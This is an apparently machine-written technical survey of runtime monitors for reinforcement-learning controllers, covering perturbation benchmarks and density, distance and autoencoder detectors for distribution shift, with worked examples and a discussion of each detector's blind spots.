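# Runtime monitoring of learned control policies: density, ensemble, autoencoder and dynamics-model detectors for distribution shift

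## What a runtime monitor of a learned controller has to detect

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. Engineers commonly freeze the policy before deploying it. A runtime monitor is a second program that runs alongside the frozen policy, reads its observations and actions, and raises an alarm when they stop resembling those from training.

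A learned controller needs a runtime monitor because the world changes after training ends. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, list mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of other actors as ordinary causes. The policy gives no warning, because a neural network returns an action for any input of the right size, including inputs that no working sensor could produce. A distribution shift is a change that gives observations or their consequences a different probability distribution from the one in training. Researchers call the resulting conditions "out of distribution", but they disagree about which changes count.

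### The lander, the policy and the alarm

Most of this research describes the controller's task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that weights early rewards more heavily than later ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

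LunarLander is a conveniently small example. In this standard test task, a simulated spacecraft has to settle on a landing pad. Its state consists of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of turn, and two flags that read 1 when a leg touches the ground. At each step the policy picks one of four actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a policy for this task over 210,000 steps using a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. They froze the policy at an average return (the sum of rewards in one episode) of about 230, which they regard as solving the task.

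Each step of a flight produces a state sₜ, an action aₜ, a reward rₜ, a next state sₜ₊₁ and a flag for whether the episode has ended. The state, action and next state together are called a transition. A detector is trained on clean data, meaning flights under normal conditions (thirty in OOD-RL-Bench, each up to 500 steps long). It then gives every step of a new flight an anomaly score zₜ, and a higher score means the step looks less like the clean data. The monitor raises an alarm when zₜ reaches a threshold h. Engineers have to choose h from clean data alone, because they rarely have recordings of the faults they want to detect. In a test, the experimenter introduces a perturbation at a known step, called the onset. Mittag and colleagues put it at step 166, a third of the way through the flight. The detection delay is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm.

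A detector's quality is usually summarized by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the alarm threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean steps score 1, 2 and 3, and two anomalous steps score 2.5 and 4. The anomalous step scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, a detector with an AUROC of 1 may still never raise an alarm if its threshold is too high. The choice of clean steps also affects the result. In a matched-time comparison, they come from a clean flight with the same random seed, at the same time steps as the anomalous ones.

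### Why an odd flight differs from an odd photograph

Methods for detecting unusual inputs were developed mostly for image classifiers, where the label given to one image has no effect on the next image. A controller's actions change the inputs it receives later. If the policy fires a lander's left engine, the lander tilts, and the policy then responds to the tilt in the next state. The policy therefore helps produce the data used to monitor it.

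Faults spread around this loop. If the left engine sticks on, the sensors and gravity remain normal, but within a few steps the lander is turning in a way it never did in training, and the policy is choosing engine commands for tilts it has rarely encountered. A detector that has no information about the engines may still flag those tilts. The tilts are a consequence of the fault, however, and Mittag and colleagues warn against treating such a detection as a diagnosis of the actuator.

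A competent policy can also make a fault harder to detect by correcting for its effects. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, applied strong disturbances to CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. Their policy compensated so well that the average reward fell by only 2 per cent and the cart and pole stayed in states familiar from training. Detectors that used states without actions scored AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.55, roughly what guessing would achieve. The disturbances showed in the effect of each action, but the policy corrected for them before they could build up into an unfamiliar state.

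### Nine ways to disturb a flight

OOD-RL-Bench contains nine perturbations, and between them they cover most of what researchers inject elsewhere. Each has a severity σ between 0 and 1.

| Perturbation | Change after onset | What still looks normal | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading gains independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of σ times that reading's spread in the clean flight | The average of each reading | Recording |
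| Dropped readings | At each step, each reading independently becomes zero with probability 0.8σ | Every reading that survives | Recording |
| Correlation break | A share σ of the state variables have their values shuffled across time | The set of values that each variable takes | Recording |
| Regime switch | Every reading moves by 2σ standard deviations and varies more widely | The rough sequence of events | Recording |
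| Delayed observations | Each state gives way to the state from up to ten steps earlier (10σ, rounded up) | Every single state | Recording |
| Stuck actuator | With probability σ at each step, the engines repeat a held action and ignore the command | The sensors and the laws of motion | Live |
| Scaled dynamics | The simulator multiplies every change of state by 1 + 1.5σ | The sensors and the engines | Live |
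| Action-conditioned dynamics | The same multiplication, but only on steps where the policy commands the main engine | Every step with another command | Live |
| Gradual drift | The multiplier climbs from 1 to 1 + 1.5σ over 200 steps, then stays there | The first steps after onset | Live |

Severity has no common scale across the rows. At σ = 0.8, a delay is eight steps long, a dropout wipes about five of the eight readings at any moment, and scaled dynamics makes the lander's state change 2.2 times as fast as it should. Nobody has shown that these are equally bad for the lander, so an average over the nine rows depends heavily on how the experimenter chose the severity scale for each one.

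The third column matters most for choosing a detector. After a correlation break, every recorded altitude is one the lander really had, but the altitudes jump about from step to step and no longer fit the velocities, so a detector that checks each variable separately would miss the fault. A dropped altitude reading is more obvious, because it places the craft on the pad while its velocity still shows it falling. But a dropped leg flag can't be detected until touchdown, because the flag is zero in the air anyway. Noise in the LunarLander set-up affects all eight variables, including the leg flags. Any noise gives a flag a value such as 0.13, which no clean flight contains, so the noise in this row is easier to detect than noise on a real altimeter would be.

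Two of the perturbations are less realistic than their names suggest. "Regime switch" only shifts and rescales the recorded values. The policy never flies in the new regime, so the result resembles readings from badly calibrated instruments. "Scaled dynamics" stands in for a change of mass, friction or engine strength, but it multiplies every change of state, including changes in position. A heavier lander would accelerate more slowly, but its position would still change at the rate given by its velocity. Scaling the position changes breaks that link, which adding a payload would not do. A model that has learned how position follows velocity may therefore detect this perturbation more easily than the faults it represents. Mittag and colleagues call their live faults proxies specific to LunarLander.

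The definitions also differ between papers, so results under the same name do not measure quite the same thing. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, adapts the nine perturbations to six tasks. Its version of action-conditioned dynamics shrinks the change of state, multiplying it by 1 − 0.8σ, whereas the first paper's version enlarges it. At σ = 0.8, a step with the chosen action has 0.36 times its normal effect in the follow-up and 2.2 times its normal effect in the first paper. For the regime switch, the follow-up multiplies the variance of each reading by (1 + 2σ)², while the first paper gives the factor as 1 + 2σ.

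### Recorded faults and live faults

As the last column of the table reflects, the experimenter creates the sensor faults by recording a normal flight flown by the policy and then corrupting the stored readings. This lets every detector score the same corrupted flight and keeps the clean original for comparison. Because the policy never receives the corrupted readings, its reactions cannot cause any difference between the two recordings.

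Editing a recording in the same way does not work for a stuck engine. Suppose the recording shows the main engine firing and the lander slowing down. An experimenter could overwrite the action with "left engine", but the states would still show a craft slowed by its main engine. If the left engine had really fired instead, the craft would have turned, the policy would have responded to the turn, and every later state would have been different. Actuator and physics faults therefore have to be introduced in the simulator while the policy is flying the lander. This makes the comparison looser, because the clean counterpart is a separate flight with the same random seed, and the two flights diverge after the fault begins.

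During a live actuator fault, the action the policy orders (the commanded action) can differ from the one the engine carries out (the executed action). OOD-RL-Bench includes the commanded action in the record that detectors read and stores the executed action separately, where detectors can't access it. Many real machines also log the commanded action. If the policy orders the main engine to fire but the left engine fires instead, the detector reads "main engine" next to a movement that the left engine caused. It can catch the fault only through that mismatch or through the unusual states that follow.

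Adding sensor faults to recorded data assumes that the policy had good readings throughout. This fits a telemetry link that corrupts the log on its way to the monitor, but not a broken altimeter, which would mislead the policy as well. Danesh and Fern instead corrupted the readings before they reached the policy. On LunarLander, their policy earned an average reward of 213.5 in normal flights, 185.8 with noisy sensors and 124.4 with some sensors shut down. They had limited the corruption to at most a fifth of the variables so that the policy would not crash at once. When Haider and colleagues ran their own policy on the same kinds of fault, Gaussian noise reduced the reward from 222 to −129, which suggests that the craft no longer landed.

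In a live sensor fault, the monitor receives bad readings of a flight that is itself going wrong, whereas in a recorded fault only the readings are bad. The recorded version isolates the corruption, but it removes the abnormal flight behavior that would often provide a second source of evidence in a real fault. This probably makes some sensor faults look harder to detect than they would be in service.

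### What counts as out of distribution

Image researchers can use labels to define what is out-of-distribution. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a picture of a lorry lies outside the set of labels, while a blurred cat is still a cat. A controller has no such set, since many different actions may be equally good in the same state. Haider and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had no common understanding of the term "out-of-distribution", and Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues still found no consensus in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025).

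Early benchmarks defined "out of distribution" broadly. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics in some tasks and corrupted the observations in others, and called both out of distribution. Danesh and Fern tested detectors on four types of sensor-injected anomaly and four types of dynamics-injected anomaly.

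Haider and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for severe changes to the decision process that alter its transition function, such as heavier limbs, an outside force or a distorted action. They exclude sensor noise because it doesn't change the dynamics. They treat it as partial observability, in which the controller no longer receives the full state, and consider it a well-understood problem with classical remedies. They also exclude minor changes. When they changed parameters by only 1 per cent, the policy's reward moved by 1 per cent or less, and they argue that a monitor shouldn't be expected to raise an alarm in such a case. They concede that the line between minor and severe is not always clear, and that a process can in theory change drastically without any effect on reward, but they set those hidden cases aside.

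Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves a large body of work on faulty observations without a name. They distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the controller observes but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition function. They call detecting either kind "generalized" out-of-distribution detection, regardless of the anomaly's severity. In their example, a self-driving car is caught in a hailstorm. Ice on the camera corrupts the images while ice on the road changes how the car brakes, and a good detector should catch both. The example is persuasive about what a monitor should cover, but it also shows a limit of the scheme, because a monitor that raises an alarm in the hail usually cannot identify which kind of anomaly it has detected.

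Prashant and colleagues start from the single transition. Let T_train be the transition function that the policy experienced in training and T_deploy the one in deployment, let Π(s₁) be the action that the policy takes in state s₁, and let δ be a tolerance. Their first condition for out-of-distribution execution is

Pr[ T_train(s₂ | s₁, Π(s₁)) ≠ T_deploy(s₂ | s₁, Π(s₁)) ] > δ.

They then replace it with a second condition, which compares the state actually reached with the average next state under training:

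Pr[ E(s under T_train) ≠ s₂ ] > δ.

The change is meant to include states where the outcome of an action is inherently unpredictable. According to Prashant and colleagues, the first condition already covered states that the policy rarely visited in training, and the second still does. A lander falling unusually fast can therefore be out of distribution even though nothing in the simulator has changed. It would not be out of distribution under the other two definitions, because nobody has disturbed the environment. Taken literally, the second condition is too strict for continuous states, because with any randomness the next state almost never equals its average exactly. The detector built by Prashant and colleagues uses a softer test, which compares a learned model's error with its errors on clean data.

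The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws another distinction, between inputs outside what the model learned and inputs outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the system's makers claim it is safe. For a car built for Europe, a rare European road sign may be outside what the model learned but inside the domain, whereas a Chinese sign is outside the domain. The fast-falling lander is like the rare sign, because its makers claimed the system could handle such a fall but the training data had few examples of it.

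The disagreement is clear when a sensor is accurate but delayed. If each state reaches the log eight steps late, every value is still correct and the lander's physics are unchanged.

Haider and colleagues treat this delay as a sensor fault and so exclude it from the term, even though a lander that times its braking by an old altitude reading may well crash. The exclusion is hard to square with their stated purpose for a detector, which is to alert when normal behaviour can no longer be expected. Nasvytis and colleagues include the delay as a sensory anomaly.

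The definition by transition probabilities gives no single answer. If "state" means the true state of the craft, the transition function has not changed and nothing is out of distribution. If it means the logged state, the answer turns on how the experimenter injected the delay:

- In a corrupted recording, the policy flew on fresh data. Once the jump at onset has passed, each logged pair of states is a real pair from a clean flight, eight steps old, and the movement between them followed from the action that the policy takes in the first state. Conditioned on Π(s₁), as Prashant and colleagues have it, the pair is perfectly normal. Only the logged action is wrong, because it belongs to a moment eight steps later.
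- In a live fault, the policy acts on the old state. The movement that appears in the log came from a command given eight steps earlier, on the strength of a reading older still. Whenever that command differs from Π(s₁), the logged transition departs from training and counts as out of distribution.

Even a detector that reads the logged action gets a weak signal here. If the policy issued the same command at both moments, eight steps apart, the record contains no contradiction.

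Benchmarks decide what counts as an anomaly through their labels. OOD-RL-Bench labels every step after onset as anomalous, and according to the follow-up study, any component of the loop between controller and environment can put a deployment out of distribution. A detector that does not flag a delayed sensor therefore scores lower there, although the 2023 definition treats that behaviour as correct. On the 1 per cent disturbances, PEDM, the dynamics-model detector that Haider and colleagues proposed, scored AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.58, close to chance. They consider this tolerable because the policy still performed its task.

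## Density and distance detectors

The simplest monitor compares each new state with the states in the clean data and raises an alarm when the new state is too far from them. It does not use the action or the state that follows. Prashant and colleagues note that learning-enabled systems often include a detector that flags unfamiliar states.

There are good reasons to monitor states alone. This approach needs no dynamics model, so it avoids errors from that source. Fitting is also fast. Across the six tasks in the follow-up study by Mittag and colleagues, the median fitting time was 0.003 seconds for a Mahalanobis detector and 0.765 seconds for a kernel density detector, compared with 44 seconds for PEDM. An alarm is also easy to interpret, since it means that the policy has not been tested in such a state. Hodge and colleagues point out that we cannot assume safety guarantees hold once a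 system leaves its operational design domain. On that view, an unfamiliar state is worth reporting even if the machine is still behaving well.

The detector's clean data, however, come from thirty flights by the finished policy, which flies well and visits a narrow range of states. The policy learned from its training flights, many of which were presumably clumsy, so a steep tilt can be far from the clean data and still have occurred often in training. Strictly, an alarm means only that the finished policy does not normally visit that state.

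### Mahalanobis distance

With one sensor, the obvious score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, (x − μ)²/σ². Mahalanobis distance extends this to several sensors and takes account of how they vary together. Fitting requires two averages over the clean states: the mean vector μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds each sensor's variance, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. The score of a new state x is

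z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, the ridge term.

The inverse is easier to understand after a rotation. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which the clean data vary independently in the linear sense, with variances ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. If c₁, c₂, … are the components of x − μ along those directions, the score becomes

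z = c₁²/(ℓ₁ + λ) + c₂²/(ℓ₂ + λ) + …

A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction where clean data hardly vary.

For two sensors with mean zero, unit variance and correlation 0.9, the determinant of Σ is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Without a ridge term, the score of a reading (a, b) is (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

- For (1.5, −1.5), the numerator is 2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25 = 8.55, and 8.55/0.19 = 45.
- For (1.5, 1.5), it is 2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25 = 0.45, and 0.45/0.19 ≈ 2.4.

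In both cases, each sensor is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, and about 13 per cent of a sensor's clean readings are at least that far away. The two points are also the same Euclidean distance from the centre, with a squared distance of 4.5. But the clean data have a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which the sensors agree and only 0.1 along the direction in which they disagree. Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives a score of about 2.4 for the point where the sensors agree and 45 for the point where they disagree. If the clean data are Gaussian, about 31 per cent of clean readings score above 2.4 and fewer than one in a billion score above 45.

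The ridge term prevents division by a number close to zero when two sensors nearly duplicate each other or one hardly moves. But it also weakens the detector, most of all in the low-variance directions, where a broken relationship between sensors would show. With λ = 0.1, the score of the contradictory reading falls from 45 to 22.5, while that of the ordinary one barely changes (to 2.25).

### Kernel density and Gaussian mixtures

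For Gaussian data, half the squared Mahalanobis distance equals the negative log density plus a constant, so the detector is in effect a density estimate that models the data as a single ellipsoidal cloud. Data from real flights may not fit this shape. For example, if a lander's legs touch the ground in 40 per cent of clean steps, each leg flag has a mean of 0.4. The Mahalanobis score is lowest at this mean, so it rates 0.4 as the most normal value, even though a working flag can only be 0 or 1.

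Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump on every clean state and adding the bumps up. With n clean states x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions, the estimated density at x is

p̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) × the sum over i of K((x − xᵢ)/h),

and the anomaly score is z = −log(p̂(x) + ε). The kernel K is the shape of the bump, usually a Gaussian, and the bandwidth h is its width. If h is too small, every clean state becomes an island and a new clean flight scores as anomalous. If h is too large, the bumps merge and the gap between "in the air" and "on the ground" fills up again. The constant ε stops the logarithm from going to infinity. It also caps the score at −log ε, so states that are far away and states that are very far away end up tied.

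A Gaussian mixture lies between the two. It models the clean data as a weighted sum of a few Gaussians, p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K), and again scores each state by −log p(x). The usual fitting procedure divides each clean state among the components in proportion to their weighted densities at that state, recomputes the means, covariances and weights from those shares, and repeats. One component might cover the descent and another the landed craft, each with its own correlations. The mixture stores only K weights, means and covariances, whereas kernel density stores all the clean states. However, the user must choose K, and a component can collapse onto a few nearly identical states unless a ridge term keeps its covariance from becoming nearly singular. Neither of the two benchmark suites from Mittag and colleagues includes a mixture, so any advantage over a single Gaussian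 on these faults remains untested.

### What happens as the state grows

Kernel density estimation needs clean states near the one being scored, and these neighbours quickly become scarce as dimensions are added. Suppose 15,000 clean states (thirty flights of 500 steps) fill a unit cube evenly, and a bump reaches 0.1 in each direction. In two dimensions, the bump covers 4 per cent of the space and about 600 states. In eight dimensions, it covers 0.2⁸, or 0.00026 per cent, and the expected number of neighbours is 0.04. Real states are correlated and fill much less than the whole cube, so neighbours are less scarce in practice, but they still become scarcer as dimensions are added. An engineer can widen the bumps until they reach some neighbours, but this blurs the shape of the density estimate, which made the method attractive.

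Distances also become less informative as dimension increases. For two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so its relative spread is √(2/d). This is 100 per cent in two dimensions but 12.5 per cent in 128, where near and far neighbours are at similar distances. The Mahalanobis detector is less affected because it assumes a shape for the distribution and estimates only d(d + 1)/2 covariance entries, which is 36 for the lander and 8,256 for 128 variables.

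The six-task study by Mittag and colleagues fits this account. The figures below are matched-time AUROCs averaged over four conditions (sensor noise, dropped readings, regime switch and stuck actuator).

| Task | Dimensions | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | 6 | 0.645 | 0.696 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.753 | 0.816 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 17 | 0.890 | 0.769 |
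| Ant (a four-legged walker) | 27 | 0.916 | 0.652 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.959 | 0.666 |
| Breakout (a small pixel game) | 128 | 0.797 | 0.693 |

Kernel density leads on the two smallest tasks and trails on the other four. Dimension probably does not fully explain this pattern. The three walking tasks involve a repeated gait, which may suit a single ellipsoid, and the kernel density detector used only a subsample of the clean states to reduce computation. Its AUROC is also higher on HalfCheetah than on Acrobot, which has about a third as many variables. The change in which method leads is better evidence for an effect of dimension than any single row.

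### Distance in a learned representation

Raw pixels make a poor space for measuring distance, because a sprite that moves by two pixels can change the image more than a real fault does. One remedy is to measure distance inside the policy network, whose hidden layers have already condensed the image into features useful for choosing an action. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach. They treat each action as a class, as if the policy were an image classifier, and fit a separate Gaussian to the features of the states in which the policy picks that action. If f(x) is the feature vector, the natural score is the distance to the closest action's Gaussian,

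z = min over a of (f(x) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₐ).

The result resembles a Gaussian mixture whose labels come from the policy, so the data needs no manual labeling. The early version of the work, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also includes a robust form of the distance. Such estimates typically rely on the most tightly grouped part of the data, so that a few bad recordings in the supposedly clean set cannot stretch the ellipsoid.

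Zhang and colleagues test the method on random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states. An adversarial state is one altered slightly to make the network choose badly. The early experiments used Atari games, and the published version adds classical control tasks and driving. In all three kinds of outlier, the state itself is unusual, so the tests don't show whether the method can detect faults that appear only in the transitions between states.

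Policy features can miss important changes because training shapes them to maximize reward, so the network may discard information that did not help. If a warning light never mattered in training, a change in the light may barely affect the features. This is useful when the light is irrelevant but dangerous when it matters. The method also needs discrete actions, or some substitute for them, and enough clean states per action. A layer of 512 features has 131,328 distinct covariance entries for each action, which are hard to estimate for an action the policy rarely takes.

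A representation can also come from a network trained separately from the policy. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, monitor a learned controller that sets 22 focusing magnets in a simulated particle accelerator. Each observation is a beam profile of 16,000 numbers, which give the beam's horizontal and vertical width and slope at 4,000 points. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct data, reduces each profile to a code of three numbers. Training pushes the codes towards a Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the code. When this distance exceeds a threshold, control passes from the learned policy to extremum seeking, a slower method that adjusts the magnets by following the measured beam quality and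 needs no model of the machine.

The test moves one magnet by up to a metre along the beamline, although the magnets never moved in training. The detector does not receive the magnet's position, but it can still detect the fault because the displaced magnet causes wide, jagged beam excursions that move the codes outside the region occupied by the training codes. A change in the physics can therefore be detected from single states if it moves them far enough.

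The margin is smaller than it looks in the picture. Saxena and Scheinker give values of roughly 2 to 4 for the central training region and 5 to 6 for the most displaced profiles, and infer that a threshold could separate them. If these are squared distances, as in their switching rule, and the codes follow a standard Gaussian in three dimensions, 17 per cent of clean profiles would fall above 5 and 11 per cent above 6, so the monitor would often take control from a policy that was working well. If they are plain distances, the training cloud is wider than the assumed Gaussian, whose average distance is only 1.6, and the Gaussian needs to be refitted to the actual codes. In addition, the autoencoder learned from 680,000 profiles made by randomly perturbing an expert's magnet settings, while the policy trained separately in simulation, so the detector and the policy are not familiar with the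 same set of profiles.

### When a high likelihood misleads

Deep generative models avoid this compression by learning a probability density over whole images, but they do not always assign low density to unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

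This happens partly because the densest point of a distribution can look unlike any sample drawn from it. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. In a standard Gaussian of that dimension, the density peaks at the origin, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away because there is far more volume at that distance than near the origin. Data that vary less than the training data can sit nearer the peak and so score as more normal than the training data do. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the house-number result largely to this kind of difference in variance.

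A plain Mahalanobis monitor can also score abnormal inputs as more normal than clean data. With 128 Gaussian variables, the squared distance for clean data averages 128 with a standard deviation of 16. If every reading freezes at its mean, the score drops to 0, eight standard deviations below average, and an alarm set only for high scores does not fire. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a typicality test, which raises an alarm when the likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This test catches the frozen sensors but misses unfamiliar inputs whose likelihood falls in the normal range.

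In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) made the deeper objection that density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose altitudes of 1 metre and 10 metres have the same density per metre. If the engineer records the logarithm of altitude instead, the density at 10 metres becomes ten times the density at 1 metre, although the flights are identical. A better generative model cannot remove this dependence, so someone still has to choose the variables and scales that determine which states count as close.

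### Displaced states and plausible states

All these detectors compute the score from one state at a time, which largely determines which faults they can catch. They should do well when a fault moves readings away from the clean data, as when the regime switches or a stuck engine eventually tips the lander into an unusual attitude. If the policy corrects for the disturbance and keeps the states ordinary, as it did in the CartPole experiment, they should do badly.

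Broken correlations fall in between. In the two-sensor example, suppose a fault shuffles one sensor's readings across time, so that the sensors become independent. Some shuffled pairs, such as (1.5, −1.5), are easy to catch, but many still agree by chance. For Gaussian data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score is 1 − √((1 − ρ²)/(4 − ρ²)), where ρ is the original correlation. This gives 0.76 for ρ = 0.9 and only 0.55 for ρ = 0.5.

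A delayed sensor is close to the worst case for density and distance detectors. In a 500-step flight with an eight-step sensor delay starting at step 166, 326 of the 334 states logged after the delay starts also occur in the clean flight over the same period. A detector that scores each state separately gives those 326 states the same scores, eight steps late. On delayed LunarLander readings, Mittag and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.504 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.509 for kernel density.

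## Autoencoder detectors

Mahalanobis and kernel density detectors cannot easily score a raw camera image. Even a small colour image of 66 by 200 pixels contains 39,600 numbers, so a Mahalanobis detector would need a covariance matrix with 784 million distinct entries. A kernel density detector would have to store the clean images and compare each new frame with all of them. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, avoids both problems. The monitor raises an alarm when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original.

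Like the density detectors, an autoencoder needs only clean data, so nobody has to label images or specify what a normal road looks like. The time it takes to score a frame doesn't depend on the size of the training set, because the trained network stores what it learned in its weights. The difference between an image and its reconstruction is also an image, so an operator can see which part of the scene caused the alarm.

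### From input to score

Let x be an input of n numbers. An encoder f turns it into a code u = f(x) of k numbers, where k is usually far smaller than n. A decoder g turns the code back into n numbers. The anomaly score is the squared error of this reconstruction,

z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to reduce the average reconstruction error on the clean data. Engineers call the code the bottleneck because all information specific to one input has to pass through it. The decoder's weights can store features that all clean images share, such as the car's own bonnet, which leaves the code to represent what varies, such as the bend of the road. The detector relies on unfamiliar images varying in ways that the code cannot represent.

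A variational autoencoder, the kind that Saxena and Scheinker used to compress beam profiles, adds randomness to the code. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each code number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that Gaussian, q(u | x). Training maximizes

E[log p(x | u)] − KL(q(u | x) ‖ p(u)).

The first term is the average log probability that the decoder assigns to the original input. If the decoder's output has Gaussian noise of fixed size, this term is the negative squared error, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The second term penalizes codes that depart from a standard Gaussian p(u). For each component of the code, with mean m and variance s², the penalty is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²), which is zero only when m = 0 and s² = 1. Codes for clean inputs therefore gather around the origin, and because codes are drawn at random, nearby codes have to decode to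 similar images. A monitor can also draw several codes for one frame and compute a score from each.

### Zero error for an extreme reading

In the two-sensor example, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the squared error measures how much the sensors disagree. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit keeps the direction in which the clean data vary most, along which the two readings are equal. It replaces both readings in (a, b) with their average, so the squared error is (a − b)²/2.

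- For (1.5, −1.5), the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 4.5, compared with an average of 0.1 on clean data.
- For (10, 10), the reconstruction is (10, 10) and the error is zero, although both sensors are ten standard deviations from their means and the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 105.

The reconstruction error measures only disagreement between the two sensors. When a fault shuffles one sensor's readings across time, the reconstruction error has an AUROC of about 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score does worse because it also counts variation in the direction where the sensors agree, and shuffled readings vary less in that direction than clean ones do. But the reconstruction error doesn't change when both sensors drift upwards together.

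The variational version helps only a little. The best linear variational autoencoder for these data multiplies the shared component by 1.8/1.9, so it reconstructs (10, 10) as roughly (9.5, 9.5) if the decoder receives the mean code. The error is about 0.55, and roughly 2 per cent of clean readings have a larger one. The penalty on codes applies only during training, on clean inputs, so the encoder can still give an extreme input an extreme code later.

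### Unfamiliar inputs that reconstruct well

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a fully trained linear autoencoder can reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from all the clean data with zero error. Such an autoencoder projects its input onto the k directions in which the clean data vary most. If the columns of V are those directions, the reconstruction of x is VVᵀx. Any input of the form a = Vc is reconstructed exactly, because VᵀV is the identity matrix and so VVᵀVc = Vc. Since c can be arbitrarily long, a can be arbitrarily far from the clean data.

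Autoencoders with non-linear units can also reconstruct points far from the training data without error. Bouman and Heskes give an example with clean data on the diagonal line through (1, 1) and a hidden unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Training can give the unit a bias that keeps it positive for all the clean data. The unit is then linear both on the data and far beyond it, so a distant point on the diagonal has no reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes also trained small non-linear networks on two-dimensional clouds and curves, mapped the regions of near-perfect reconstruction, and saw similar behaviour.

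Besides extrapolating poorly, an autoencoder can reproduce inputs that fall between groups of clean data. If a lander's two leg flags are always (0, 0) or (1, 1) in the clean data, a one-number code that represents both groups along a straight line also reproduces the impossible reading (0.4, 0.4). A wider bottleneck makes this worse, and with as many code numbers as inputs, the network can copy whatever it receives. Bouman and Heskes report that a small enough code prevents copying, but not the failures outside and between the clean groups.

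One fix is to monitor the code as well as the reconstruction error. Denouden and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, add a distance measured in code space. In the two-sensor example, the code of (10, 10) is about 14.1 and clean codes have a variance of 1.9, so the squared distance is 105 and the detector now catches this extreme reading. The contradictory reading (1.5, −1.5) has a code of zero, the most normal value possible, but the detector still catches it by its reconstruction error.

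Bouman and Heskes object that distances between codes don't always work, because anomalies can have codes close to normal ones. This objection is weaker when code distance is combined with reconstruction error. If an input has nearly the same code as a clean input, a smooth decoder gives both nearly the same reconstruction, so if both reconstructions are accurate, the two inputs must be close to each other. A Mahalanobis distance doesn't quite provide this guarantee, because it measures how far a code is from the centre of all clean codes, and that centre can lie in a gap between two groups of clean codes.

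Images pose a further difficulty because the squared error counts every pixel equally. A pedestrian who fills 10 by 20 pixels covers 1.5 per cent of a 66 by 200 image. If the reconstruction omits the pedestrian and is wrong by 0.5 on each of those pixels (on a scale from 0 to 1), the mean squared error rises by about 0.004. A reconstruction that is too bright by 0.1 everywhere adds 0.01, so a harmless difference in light raises the score more than the missing pedestrian does.

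### Navigation, braking and steering

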